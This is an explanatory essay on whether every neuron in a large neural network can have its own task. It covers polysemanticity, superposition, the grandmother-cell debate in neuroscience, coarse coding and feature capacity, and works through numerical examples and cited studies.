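# Can Every Neuron in a Very Large Neural Network Be Assigned a Distinct Task?

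## What would it mean for every neuron to have its own task?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units, called neurons by loose analogy with brain cells. Training adjusts the numerical weights that connect these units until the function performs well on examples. Nobody writes the intermediate steps, so the people who build a network that translates sentences or recognises faces usually cannot explain how it does so. Interpretability research tries to recover those steps. This would be easiest if each neuron did one job that a person could name. Bereska and Gavves (2024) point out in their survey of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, that explaining a whole network would then be no harder than describing all its neurons and the connections between them.

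Whether we could describe a very large network by assigning each neuron its own task depends a good deal on what we mean by "neuron" and "task."

### Neurons, layers and activations

A neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a nonlinear function. The result is its activation. For example, a neuron might have three inputs, weights of 0.5, −1 and 1, and a bias of −0.5. Its nonlinear function might be the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. On the input (2, 1, 3), the total is 1 − 1 + 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so the activation is 2.5. On (1, 3, 1), the total is 0.5 − 3 + 1 − 0.5 = −2, so the activation is 0. Roughly, this neuron detects inputs whose third number is large compared with the second.

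A layer is a set of neurons that work side by side on the same inputs, and its width is the number of neurons in it. A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. It has a stack of blocks, each of which updates these vectors in two steps. First, an attention step moves information between tokens. Then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer separately expands each token's vector into a much longer list of activations and projects that list back to the original length. The transformer's neurons are the units in the expanded list. Each neuron has input weights and an output vector, which the layer multiplies by the neuron's activation and adds to the token's vector. Asking what a neuron does can therefore be a question about its input side or its output side.

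In some recent models, the same neuron can push the prediction in two opposite directions, which makes its task a little harder to state than it was for the ReLU neuron above. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes these gated neurons in models such as Llama, a family of language models from Meta. Each has two sets of input weights and so computes two totals. It passes the first through Swish, a smoothed relative of the ReLU, and multiplies the result by the second. If the totals are 3 and 2, the activation is about 5.7. If they are 3 and −2, it is about −5.7, and the layer subtracts the neuron's output vector instead of adding it.

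Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the dimensions from which one can count the neurons of three real models:

| Model | Length of each token's vector | MLP layers | Neurons per layer | Neurons in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 32 | 14,336 | 458,752 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 80 | 28,672 | 2,293,760 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 126 | 53,248 | 6,709,248 |

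The models' names give their number of weights in billions. The largest model has about fifty times as many weights as the smallest, but fewer than fifteen times as many neurons. Much of the difference is because its neurons are larger. A gated neuron has three weight vectors (two for input, one for output), each as long as a token's vector, so it has 12,288 weights in the 8B model and 49,152 in the 405B model.

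### Features, and neurons as axes

The natural candidate for a neuron's task is to represent a feature, which is a property of the input or an intermediate result that the network computes. For example, a feature could be that a picture contains a dog's snout, that a text is in French, or that the state in question is Texas.

A sharper definition of a feature has proved hard to find. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but this makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, but a network that predicts the shapes of proteins may well track some chemical structure that no chemist has named. The third counts whatever properties a sufficiently large network reliably gives a neuron of their own. Elhage and colleagues wrote with the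 third in mind and admitted that it is slightly circular. The circularity is a problem when asking whether features and neurons match, because the definition guarantees that every feature gets its own neuron in some large enough network. The looser definition, a property that the network represents, leaves open whether every feature ever gets one.

The activations of a layer with *n* neurons form a point in an *n*-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. Elhage and colleagues argue that networks mostly represent features as directions in this space. A feature with direction *w* and strength *x* contributes *x* times *w* to the activations, and the contributions of different features add up. A feature has a neuron to itself when its direction runs along that neuron's axis and no other feature's direction has any component along that axis.

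In some parts of a network, there is no reason to expect meaningful directions to line up with the axes. One example is a word embedding, the table that gives each word its vector. One could rotate all those vectors and apply the reverse rotation in the weights that follow, and the model would behave the same, so the individual axes have no particular meaning. An MLP layer is different because it applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so a rotation just before that step changes the result. Researchers say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that its architecture treats the neuron axes differently from all other directions. This makes it sensible to ask what a single neuron represents, though it doesn't guarantee an answer.

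A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that is active on images of both cats and cars. Polysemantic neurons are common, especially in language models, and the leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features lie along overlapping directions, but a suitable procedure can still recover each one.

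"Polysemantic" and "in superposition" mean different things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a small example. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, A and B. At first A's direction is (1, 0) and B's is (0, 1), so each feature has its own neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees changes A's to (1/√2, 1/√2) and B's to (−1/√2, 1/√2).

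| Features present | Activations before the rotation | Activations after the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| A only | 1 and 0 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| B only | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| A and B | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |

After the rotation, both neurons respond to both features, so a researcher who studied the second neuron by itself would rightly call it polysemantic. Yet the two feature directions are still at right angles, so each feature can be read exactly, without interference from the other. The sum of the two activations divided by √2 is the strength of A, and the second activation minus the first, divided by √2, is the strength of B. Nothing is in superposition. Overlap would become unavoidable only with a third feature, because a plane can hold at most two mutually perpendicular directions.

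In the rotated layer, someone who found the right rotation could turn the axes back and list two directions with one feature each. That list would be as short and complete as a list of neurons would have been. No rotation can do that for a layer with more features than dimensions. Bereska and Gavves also mention a third possibility, the hypothesis that noise during training spreads single features over several neurons, so polysemantic neurons might appear even in a network with more than enough neurons for its features.

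### Three claims in one sentence

"Every neuron has its own task" can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another.

The weakest claim, which could be called the response claim, is that each neuron responds to one thing. To be useful, it has to mean both that the neuron is active when the feature is present and that it is inactive when the feature is absent. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active on pets. Given pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, it responds to the first three. The label "animal" fits every picture that activates the neuron, just as "pet" does, so a researcher who looks only at those pictures cannot reject it. The label "dog" is too narrow, since it excludes the cat. A measure that penalises both kinds of error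 (the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the label, divided by the number that do either) gives "pet" a score of 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

Labels that look good on the strongest activations can do badly on this stricter test. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (OpenAI, 2023) used GPT-4 to label every neuron of an older model, GPT-2 XL, and reported that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) then tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with the best-scoring labels. On average, these neurons were active on 64% of the test phrases that fitted their label, and the label fitted only half of the phrases on which the neuron was active. The original score did not reveal these errors because it was based on ten text passages per neuron, five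 with top activations and five chosen at random. If a neuron responds only to "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001", ten passages will rarely include a "2001" that would reveal the mistake.

Even if a label passes, it describes only what activates the neuron, and the network may not use that information. The job claim is that each neuron makes one particular difference to what the network does, which can be tested by changing the neuron's activation and observing the output. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL prompts of the form "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the activations of chosen neurons with the values they take for a different year. If those neurons encode the year, the answer should change accordingly. Across several such tasks, groups of neurons that OpenAI's labels linked to the relevant concept did about as well as random groups of the same size, except for numbers,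 where they did somewhat better.

A neuron may respond to one clear concept and promote a different one. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a unit that is active on sentences about business and financial competition and, when amplified, makes the model write about war. Both facts are needed to see the unit's job, which is to promote "war" in phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". In their tests, which included 2,560 MLP neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, descriptions based on activating inputs were better at predicting what activates a unit, and descriptions based on its outputs were generally better at predicting its effect.

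The matching claim is about the whole network. It holds if every neuron responds to one feature and does one job with it, no two neurons have the same job, and every job has a neuron. This is a one-to-one correspondence between neurons and jobs. It is the strongest of the three claims because it includes the other two and adds two conditions that can't be checked by inspecting neurons one at a time. Suppose a layer has four neurons, two of which respond only to French text and two only to digits. The response claim is true of all four, but they do not have distinct tasks. If the network also tracks whether a sentence is a question, and does so in its attention steps, a list of the four neurons omits that job.

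Something similar happens in a real model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked out 23 neurons with especially meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups by their apparent role in the reasoning. The groups included two neurons for Texas, four for "say a capital" and three for "say Austin". Across 50 such questions, changing the activation of just one of the "say a capital" neurons could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. This is good evidence that the neuron has a job, but no evidence that it is the only neuron with that job. The other three neurons in its group suggest that it is not.

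The matching claim is only interesting if there is some way to say what the tasks are without starting from the neurons. Otherwise, one could define a neuron's task as "whatever this neuron does", and the claim would be trivial, because any two neurons with different weights compute different functions. A defender of the claim could argue that the four capital neurons do slightly different things in slightly different contexts, and so have four distinct tasks. That may be right, but with fine enough distinctions, any two neurons with different weights would have distinct tasks.

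For the same reason, a complete list of neuron labels does not show that every neuron has its own task. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released descriptions of all of the roughly 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Such a list does not establish whether two neurons share a task, or whether the model represents things missing from the list.

### The argument from capacity

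The main argument against a neuron-by-neuron list concerns representational capacity, which is how many features a network can represent, or how many functions it can compute, to an accuracy that must be specified. Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities that researchers have called capacity, including the ratio of features to dimensions, the width a layer needs to recover its features accurately, and the range of functions a network can compute. A result about one of these quantities does not necessarily apply to another.

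1. A list of neurons and their tasks explains a whole network only if neurons and tasks match one to one.
2. The features that are useful to a network are mostly sparse: out of all the possible ones, only a few are active on any one input.
3. When features are sparse, a layer can represent and compute more of them than it has neurons, at a tolerable cost in errors, and training tends to produce layers that do.
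4. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, the two cannot match one to one.
5. As networks gain representational capacity, the number of features they represent grows faster than the number of their neurons.
6. Therefore, in a very large network, not every neuron has a distinct task, and the idea that each does becomes less plausible as capacity grows.

The conclusion denies only the matching claim. Thousands of neurons in the same network could still each respond to one thing or do one job. Premise 4 is simple counting, but premises 2, 3 and 5 are claims about data, training and trained networks, and they could be false. Premise 5 brings in size. Without it, someone could accept that small networks are crowded and reply that they just need more neurons. Llama 3.1 405B has about 6.25 million more neurons than Llama 3.1 8B, and Elhage and colleagues, in their preferred definition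 of a feature, hoped that a sufficiently large model would give a neuron to each of the properties that share neurons in smaller models.

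## Why did psychologists and neuroscientists already dispute one unit per concept?

People argued about one unit per concept long before language models existed, because the same question arises about the brain. Somebody who recognises thousands of faces, words and objects must have cells whose activity differs between them. Some cells might stand for one thing each, or each thing might correspond to a pattern over many cells that also serve for other things. In the 1980s psychologists began to study both options in small simulated networks, where they could work out the drawbacks of each.

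### Grandmother cells

The term "grandmother cell", for a cell that stands for one thing, comes from a joke. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces it to a story that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In the story, a neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, in whatever form she appears, and removes them from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Afterwards Portnoy remembers the blintzes his mother cooked and knows what a mother is, but has no idea that he had one. The surgeon then moves on to the cells for grandmothers, which gave the term its name.

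Jerzy Konorski, a Polish neurophysiologist, had made the same proposal seriously in 1967. Earlier experiments had shown that cells at successive stages of the visual system respond to increasingly complex patterns. Konorski suggested that this progression continues up to "gnostic" units, which respond to faces, hands, places and other meaningful things. A few years later, Gross and his colleagues found neurons in monkeys that fired selectively to hands or faces, and Konorski took them as confirmation. But Gross thinks it is more likely that groups of face cells identify a face together, because even the most selective ones usually also fire, though more weakly, to a variety of other faces.

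Lettvin's story has 18,000 cells for a single concept. Gross points out that there could be many grandmother cells with identical responses, so that losing one or two would do no harm. Such cells would satisfy the response claim, that each neuron responds to one thing, but violate the matching claim, that no two neurons have the same job.

Redundancy also makes the theory hard to test through brain damage. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016) reports no known case of a patient who lost recognition of a single, highly familiar object, and treats this as evidence that such cells have no causal role. Even if no such case exists, this is weak evidence, because a stroke can't target particular cells as Lettvin's surgeon did. If the cells for one grandmother are scattered among those for other people, no natural injury will remove only hers.

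### Counting patterns

In *Distributed Representations* (1986), Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart gave the two options the names researchers still use. In a local representation, each item has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many items.

A distributed code seems better on a simple count of how many items it can represent. If *n* units can each be on or off, a local code can represent *n* items, one per unit. A distributed code, which gives each item a pattern across the units, could represent up to 2ⁿ. With ten units, that is 10 items for the local code and up to 1,024 for the distributed one.

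This comparison assumes that only one item is present at a time. If any number of items can be present, a local code with twenty units also uses all 1,048,576 patterns, one for each subset of its twenty items. To compare the codes fairly, suppose that exactly *k* of *N* items are present and that every combination needs a different pattern. Then the number of combinations, *N*!/(*k*!(*N* − *k*)!), cannot exceed 2²⁰.

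| Items present at once | Most items that 20 on-off units could distinguish |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 1,448 |
| 3 | 185 |
| 10 | 22 |
| any number | 20 |

These are upper limits, and a usable code may fall well short of them, but they show how much the capacity argument depends on its second premise, that only a few features are active on any one input. Patterns can represent more than fifty thousand times as many items as dedicated units when one item is present at a time, but only two more items when ten are present at once.

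Sharing units between concepts can make a code ambiguous when it represents several items at once. Suppose four units represent a cat by turning on units 1 and 2, a dog by 3 and 4, a car by 1 and 3, and a tree by 2 and 4. Each item has a distinct pattern, but a cat and a dog together turn on all four units, and so do a car and a tree, so the two pairs can't be told apart. A network that has to represent several items at once can therefore benefit from more selective units, which is one of the better arguments for local codes.

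### Coarse coding

Hinton and colleagues worked out a less obvious advantage of sharing units. They asked how accurately a fixed number of on-off units can record a dot's position on a surface, and measured accuracy by how often the pattern of active units changes as the dot moves in a straight line.

A network could use 10,000 units to represent the position of a dot in a square with sides of one metre. A local code divides the square into a grid of 100 by 100 cells, with one unit for each, so the active unit changes about once per centimetre as the dot moves from left to right. Giving 5,000 units to the horizontal position and 5,000 to the vertical narrows the steps to a fifth of a millimetre. But with two dots, this second code runs into the binding problem, because two horizontal and two vertical units are active and nothing indicates which horizontal position goes with which vertical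 one.

Coarse coding instead assigns each unit a large circle, and the unit is on whenever the dot is inside it. The circles' centres are scattered at random, and the circles overlap heavily. If the radius is 5 centimetres, a line across the square cuts every circle whose centre lies within 5 centimetres of it. That band covers a tenth of the square, so the line cuts about 1,000 circles. A dot moving along the line enters and leaves each of them, so the pattern of active units changes about 2,000 times, or once every half millimetre. Doubling the radius doubles the number of circles on the line and halves the distance between changes.

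| Code with 10,000 units | Units on for one dot | Average step | Two dots at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per small square | 1 | 1 cm | clear if they are in different squares |
| Separate units for each coordinate | 2 | 0.2 mm | ambiguous |
| Circles of radius 5 cm | about 79 | 0.5 mm | clear if roughly 10 cm or more apart |
| Circles of radius 10 cm | about 314 | 0.25 mm | clear if roughly 20 cm or more apart |

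Units with larger circles locate the dot more precisely because the dot must lie inside all the active circles and outside all the others, and this region is tiny. In a space with *k* dimensions, the accuracy of coarse coding is proportional to *n* × *r*^(*k* − 1), where *n* is the number of units and *r* is the radius. The accuracy of a local code grows only with the *k*th root of *n*. For a feature with six dimensions, such as the position and orientation of an edge in space, doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy of coarse coding by 32.

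The last column of the table shows the drawback. Hinton and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the circles should be about as wide as the spacing between dots that are present together. If the features are so dense that a local code would have half its units on, coarse coding only makes things worse. A second drawback arises when later units use the code. If they simply add up the effects of the active units, nearby dots must have similar effects, because they share most of their circles. This suits few tasks other than those where neighbouring positions call for similar responses.

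### More words than units

Hinton and colleagues showed that words can share units, even though they look like the best case for dedicated units because a word's spelling usually reveals little about its meaning. In their scheme, each middle unit responds to a set of *w* words, and each word turns on *u* of these units. An active unit supports every element of meaning (such as "is an animal") that belongs to any word in its set. An element becomes active only if all *u* active units support it.

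The correct elements always pass this test. A wrong element passes only if every one of the *u* sets happens to contain some other word with that element. If a proportion *p* of all words have the element, the probability of this is

(1 − (1 − *p*)^(*w* − 1))^*u*.

The scheme can hold several times more words than it has units, but only when the elements of meaning are rare. If each unit covers 40 words and each word turns on 10 units, there are four times as many words as units. An element of meaning that belongs to one word in a hundred then appears wrongly about once in 78,000 cases, while one that belongs to one word in ten appears wrongly 85% of the time.

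They also trained a network with 20 middle units to produce the meanings of 20 words. Each word could have had its own unit, but the network learned a shared code and gave the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing one middle unit typically made several words slightly less reliable rather than deleting one word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and 83 of these were the exact meaning of another word. Because the network had enough units, the experiment provides little evidence about capacity, but it does show that training can produce sharing even without a shortage.

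Besides increasing capacity, sharing units between concepts helps a network generalise. If a network represents chimpanzees and gorillas with similar patterns, learning that chimpanzees like onions will automatically raise its estimate that gorillas do too. With separate units for the two animals, it would need some extra mechanism to do this. The overlap causes interference, however, when the animals differ in the relevant way.

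### Mixed selectivity

Giving each item a distinct pattern is not always enough, because other units must be able to use the patterns. Hinton and colleagues illustrate this with two words, "wig" and "leg", and two non-words, "weg" and "lig". Suppose a decision unit adds up a weight for each letter and fires when the total exceeds a threshold. For the unit to fire only for the words, their combined total must be higher than that of the non-words. No choice of weights can achieve this, because the two pairs contain the same letters and so have the same combined total.

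Two extra units solve the problem, one for "w" followed by "i" and one for "l" followed by "e". Neuroscientists use the term mixed selectivity for neurons whose responses depend on a mixture of things, and Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, equate it with polysemanticity. But a polysemantic neuron may be active for either cats or cars, whereas the "wi" unit needs both of its letters. Whether that unit counts as having a mixed response or exactly one task depends on whether we list single letters or pairs of letters.

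Mixing can require many units if every combination gets its own. Three-letter strings need 78 units if there is one for each letter in each position (26 × 3), but 17,576 if there is one for each complete string. Most tasks need only some of the combinations, and it is hard to know in advance which ones, so Hinton and colleagues preferred to let a learning procedure find them.

### The case for local codes

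Some psychologists continued to defend local codes. Mike Page published a "localist manifesto" in 2000. In *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009), Bowers challenged the view that the brain codes knowledge in a distributed way, drawing on recordings of neurons that responded very selectively to familiar things.

Bowers distinguishes what a neuron responds to from what it codes for. His example is a 1981 model of reading with one unit per word. The input "blur" strongly activates the unit for "blur" and, because the words look alike, weakly activates the unit for "blue". The "blue" unit responds to both words but codes only for "blue". A neuron that responds to several things may therefore still have a single task. This is a fair caution about the response claim, though it applies better to similar words than to unrelated things such as cats and cars.

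Plaut and McClelland replied in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010) that the distinction undermines Bowers's own evidence. They take "codes for" to refer to where the network stores its knowledge, which is in the connections. In the reading model, removing the unit for "time" removes the model's knowledge of "time" as a word, whereas removing a unit from the 20-word network above had no such effect. Recordings measure activity, and both local and distributed knowledge can produce a selective response, so recordings alone cannot distinguish between them.

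Their other objection is about what counts as one thing. Suppose Bowers eats a piece of toast for breakfast. He has never seen that piece before, so he cannot have a unit for it. If he has a unit for toast in general, it will not capture differences that sometimes matter, such as the kind of bread or whether there is jam on it. If he has a unit for every piece he has ever eaten, recognising a new piece uses many of those units, so the knowledge is distributed.

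Bowers, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, stresses that the theory concerns only familiar items, and that nobody proposed neurons for novel faces or thoughts. The theory therefore doesn't need a unit for something like this morning's toast. But this restriction leaves open which familiar categories get a unit, and localists need to settle that before anyone can compare the number of units with the number of concepts.

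The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Plaut and McClelland deny that distributed codes must have many active units or units that cannot be interpreted. They expect training to produce denser activity when similar inputs need similar outputs. When similar inputs need different outputs, as with words and faces, they expect sparser activity, because sparse patterns interfere less. They also note that Paul Smolensky, a leading theorist of distributed representation, thought it did not matter to the approach whether individual units could be interpreted.

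### Concept cells in people

The most famous recordings in this debate came from eight patients with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) showed each patient about 90 pictures of people, animals, objects and buildings, then showed several different pictures of whatever had produced a response. One neuron fired for all seven pictures of Jennifer Aniston by herself, but not for pictures of her with Brad Pitt or of any other person or thing. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name.

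They recorded 993 signals, some from single neurons and others from small groups that the electrodes could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same person or thing. Eight of the 51 responded to two different people or things. Six of the eight came from groups, so different neurons may have responded to each person or thing. Only the other two signals are direct evidence that a single neuron responded to both.

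There is a better reason to doubt that each cell responded to only one concept. Quian Quiroga and colleagues had about half an hour per session and could test only a tiny fraction of what a patient would recognise. If each cell responded to just one thing, they would have been unlikely to find a picture that triggered it as often as they did.

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned this reasoning into an estimate. From 1,425 recorded signals, they inferred that a typical neuron in this region responds to between 0.2% and 1% of things. At 0.54%, the value they used as an illustration, each neuron responds to roughly 50 to 150 things if an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000. If the region has a billion neurons, each thing activates about five million of them.

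Bowers suggested that those 50 to 150 things might all be the same person. Plaut and McClelland replied that if each neuron responded to one thing, and that were 0.2% of the things someone could recognise, the total would be only 500, which is far too few.

The estimate rests on the debatable assumptions that all the neurons are equally selective and that they respond independently. Waydo and colleagues regard it as an upper bound, because electrodes miss silent neurons and patients saw mostly familiar things. If the cells track what a person has seen recently, each might respond to only one or a few of the hundreds of things the region is tracking at the time. Even then, a single thing would activate millions of neurons, so neurons and concepts would not match one to one.

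The recordings also do not show what these cells contribute to recognition. Quian Quiroga and colleagues point out that patients who have lost parts of this region on both sides of the brain can generally still perceive images. Bowers, Martin and Gale argue in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments* that the real issue is how the visual system identifies familiar things, and that recordings from a memory region cannot settle this in favor of either view.

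The debate established that a group of units can represent more items than it has members, provided that few items are present at once and the units that read the code can tolerate or suppress some errors. Whether a trained network will do this depends on the task and the learning procedure. The counting arguments assume units that are either on or off, while artificial neurons have graded activations. For these neurons, superposition uses overlapping directions much as coarse coding uses overlapping circles. The number of features that fit depends on how much interference the network can tolerate.

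## How can a layer hold more features than it has neurons?

A layer can hold more features than it has neurons if the features have overlapping directions and are rarely active together. An example with two or three features is the easiest way to see how this works and how it goes wrong.

### Two features in one number

In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features, *f*₁ and *f*₂, are each present (1) with probability *p* and absent (0) otherwise, independently of each other. A layer with one dimension stores only their difference, *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. The next step estimates *f*₁ as ReLU(*h*) and *f*₂ as ReLU(−*h*).

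| Features present | Probability | Stored number | Features read back | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (1 − *p*)² | 0 | neither | 0 |
| first only | *p*(1 − *p*) | 1 | first only | 0 |
| second only | *p*(1 − *p*) | −1 | second only | 0 |
| both | *p*² | 0 | neither | 2 |

The code fails only when both features are present, because they cancel out. Its average total error is therefore 2*p*². If the layer instead stored the first feature and always reported the second as absent, the error would be *p*. For features that are present 1% of the time, sharing reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. Sharing is better whenever *p* is below one half. (That is slightly generous to sharing, because a layer that drops the second feature would do better to guess its average value, *p*, than to guess zero. Against that guess, sharing wins only when *p* is below one third.)

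A ReLU neuron cannot output −1, but with a bias it can use the same code shifted up by 1. With weights of 1 and −1 and a bias of 1, its activation is 2 for the first feature alone, 0 for the second alone, and 1 for neither or both. Two neurons in the next layer can then subtract the 1 and recover the features as before, and errors will be rare. So a single polysemantic neuron can carry two features.

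This gain requires a nonlinear readout. Without one, the best estimate of *f*₁ is a straight-line function of *h*. Half of the variance of *h* comes from *f*₁ and half from *f*₂, so a linear estimate can explain at most half of the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. The unexplained halves add up to *p*(1 − *p*), the same error as storing one feature and guessing the average of the other, so sharing gains nothing. More generally, if *d* uncorrelated features with equal variance share *n* dimensions, a linear readout leaves at least *d* − *n* features' worth of variance unexplained.

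### Three features in a plane

In two dimensions, three features can point in directions 120 degrees apart, such as (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). The next step reads a feature by taking the dot product of the stored vector with the feature's direction (multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding the products) and applying a ReLU. The dot product of two directions of length 1 measures their overlap, which is 0 if they are perpendicular, 1 if they are the same and −1 if they are opposite. Each pair of these three directions has an overlap of −1/2.

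| Strengths of the three features | Dot products | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one of the three features is active, the network recovers it exactly at any strength, because its interference with the other two is negative and the ReLU sets that to zero. When two equally strong features are active, the network recovers each at half strength. If one is less than half as strong as the other, the weaker one is lost. If each feature is either on or off, and is on 10% of the time, the average total error is 0.0165. Dropping one of the three features would give an error of 0.1, and giving one its own dimension while putting the other two in opposite directions would give 0.02.

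A better readout could correct the second and third rows of the table, but nothing can correct the last one. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with colours in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. If the three directions stand for red, green and blue, then a dark red (one third red and nothing else) and a salmon (full red with two thirds each of green and blue) are the same point in the plane. The salmon is the dark red plus equal amounts of red, green and blue, which cancel, so no readout can distinguish them. If at most two of red, green and blue can be present at once, each point corresponds to only one colour, but the code can't represent salmon or white.

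### Features that training keeps, shares or drops

We chose both of these codes by hand. In the experiment that made superposition a central topic in interpretability, Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would produce such codes. They generated artificial inputs in which each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1. A small network had to compress these features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them, using the same directions for storing and reading, a bias for each feature, and a ReLU at the end. Errors in each feature were weighted by its importance. They mainly varied the features' importance and their density, the probability that a feature is active.

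With 20 features and 5 dimensions, a version without the final ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The version with the ReLU did the same when all features were always active. As the features became sparser, this version stored more of them by putting pairs in opposite directions, as in *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. The less important features were the first to share a dimension. A version with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

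The bias helps when there are too many features for all the interference to be negative. A slightly negative bias cancels small positive readings for features that are absent. It also weakens the readings for features that are present, but larger weights can make up for this.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension to isolate the choice between keeping, sharing and dropping. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and the density of both from 100% down to 1%. The second feature was either dropped, stored opposite the first, or given the whole dimension. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp, like those in a phase diagram, which shows the temperatures and pressures at which a substance is solid, liquid or gas.

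The on-off code gives a rough version of this diagram. If errors in the second feature count *I* times as much as errors in the first, the weighted error is *Ip* for dropping the second, *p* for dropping the first, and (1 + *I*)*p*² for sharing. For equally important features, sharing gives the lowest error at any density below 50%. If one is ten times as important as the other, sharing is best only below about 9%, and above that the more important feature should have the dimension to itself. The boundaries are sharp because the best choice switches as soon as another option has a lower error.

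In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the version without biases exactly and found another outcome. When both features are dense and important, they can point in the same direction, so the network outputs their average for each. The two features then share a dimension, but this superposition isn't useful because the output doesn't distinguish between them.

The directions a network gives its features also depend on which features occur together. In networks with two dimensions and four features, features that always occurred together usually got perpendicular directions, while those that never did got opposite ones. Opposite directions fail only when both features are present at once, so they are harmless for features that never occur together.

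These networks have no nonlinear function in their compressed layer, so its dimensions are not really neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another version with ten features of decreasing importance and five hidden units, each with a ReLU. They trained 1,000 networks at each density and examined the best.

| Density of the features | Neurons with one feature | Neurons that share | Features stored |
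|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 20% to 50% | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 15% | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 12% | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 5% to 8% | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 4% or less | 0 | 5 | 10 |

At the lowest densities, each feature corresponds to a pair of neurons, and five neurons form ten pairs. At intermediate densities, some neurons represent a single feature while others in the same layer are polysemantic, as in many real networks. At a density of 20% to 50%, a researcher who correctly identified only the single-feature neurons would miss half of the stored features.

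This version is the closest to our question, but its hidden ReLUs don't help the network reconstruct its inputs. If they are given biases, training makes the biases positive enough that the neurons behave linearly. A real layer has to compute something with its neurons, which may change which features can share neurons.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced basic results from the networks without hidden ReLUs, so those results are unlikely to come from a coding error. Redwood also found that the phase diagrams look quite different with other activation functions. Elhage and colleagues thought superposition was likely to occur in real networks, but were much less sure about the particular arrangements of directions.

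### Feature capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain the same three outcomes as the division of a limited budget. They define the capacity of feature *i*, whose direction is *w*ᵢ, as

*C*ᵢ = (*w*ᵢ · *w*ᵢ)² / Σⱼ (*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all the features, including *i* itself. It can be thought of as the fraction of a dimension that the feature occupies. It is 1 if the feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others, and they set it to 0 for a feature that the layer does not store. Each feature in an opposite pair has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and each in the triangle has 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

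The capacities of all the features cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions. The pair's two capacities of 1/2 add up to 1, and the triangle's three capacities of 2/3 add up to 2, so both reach this limit. Elhage and colleagues had called a feature's capacity its "dimensionality". When they trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at fractions such as 1/2, 2/3 (triangles) and 2/5 (pentagons).

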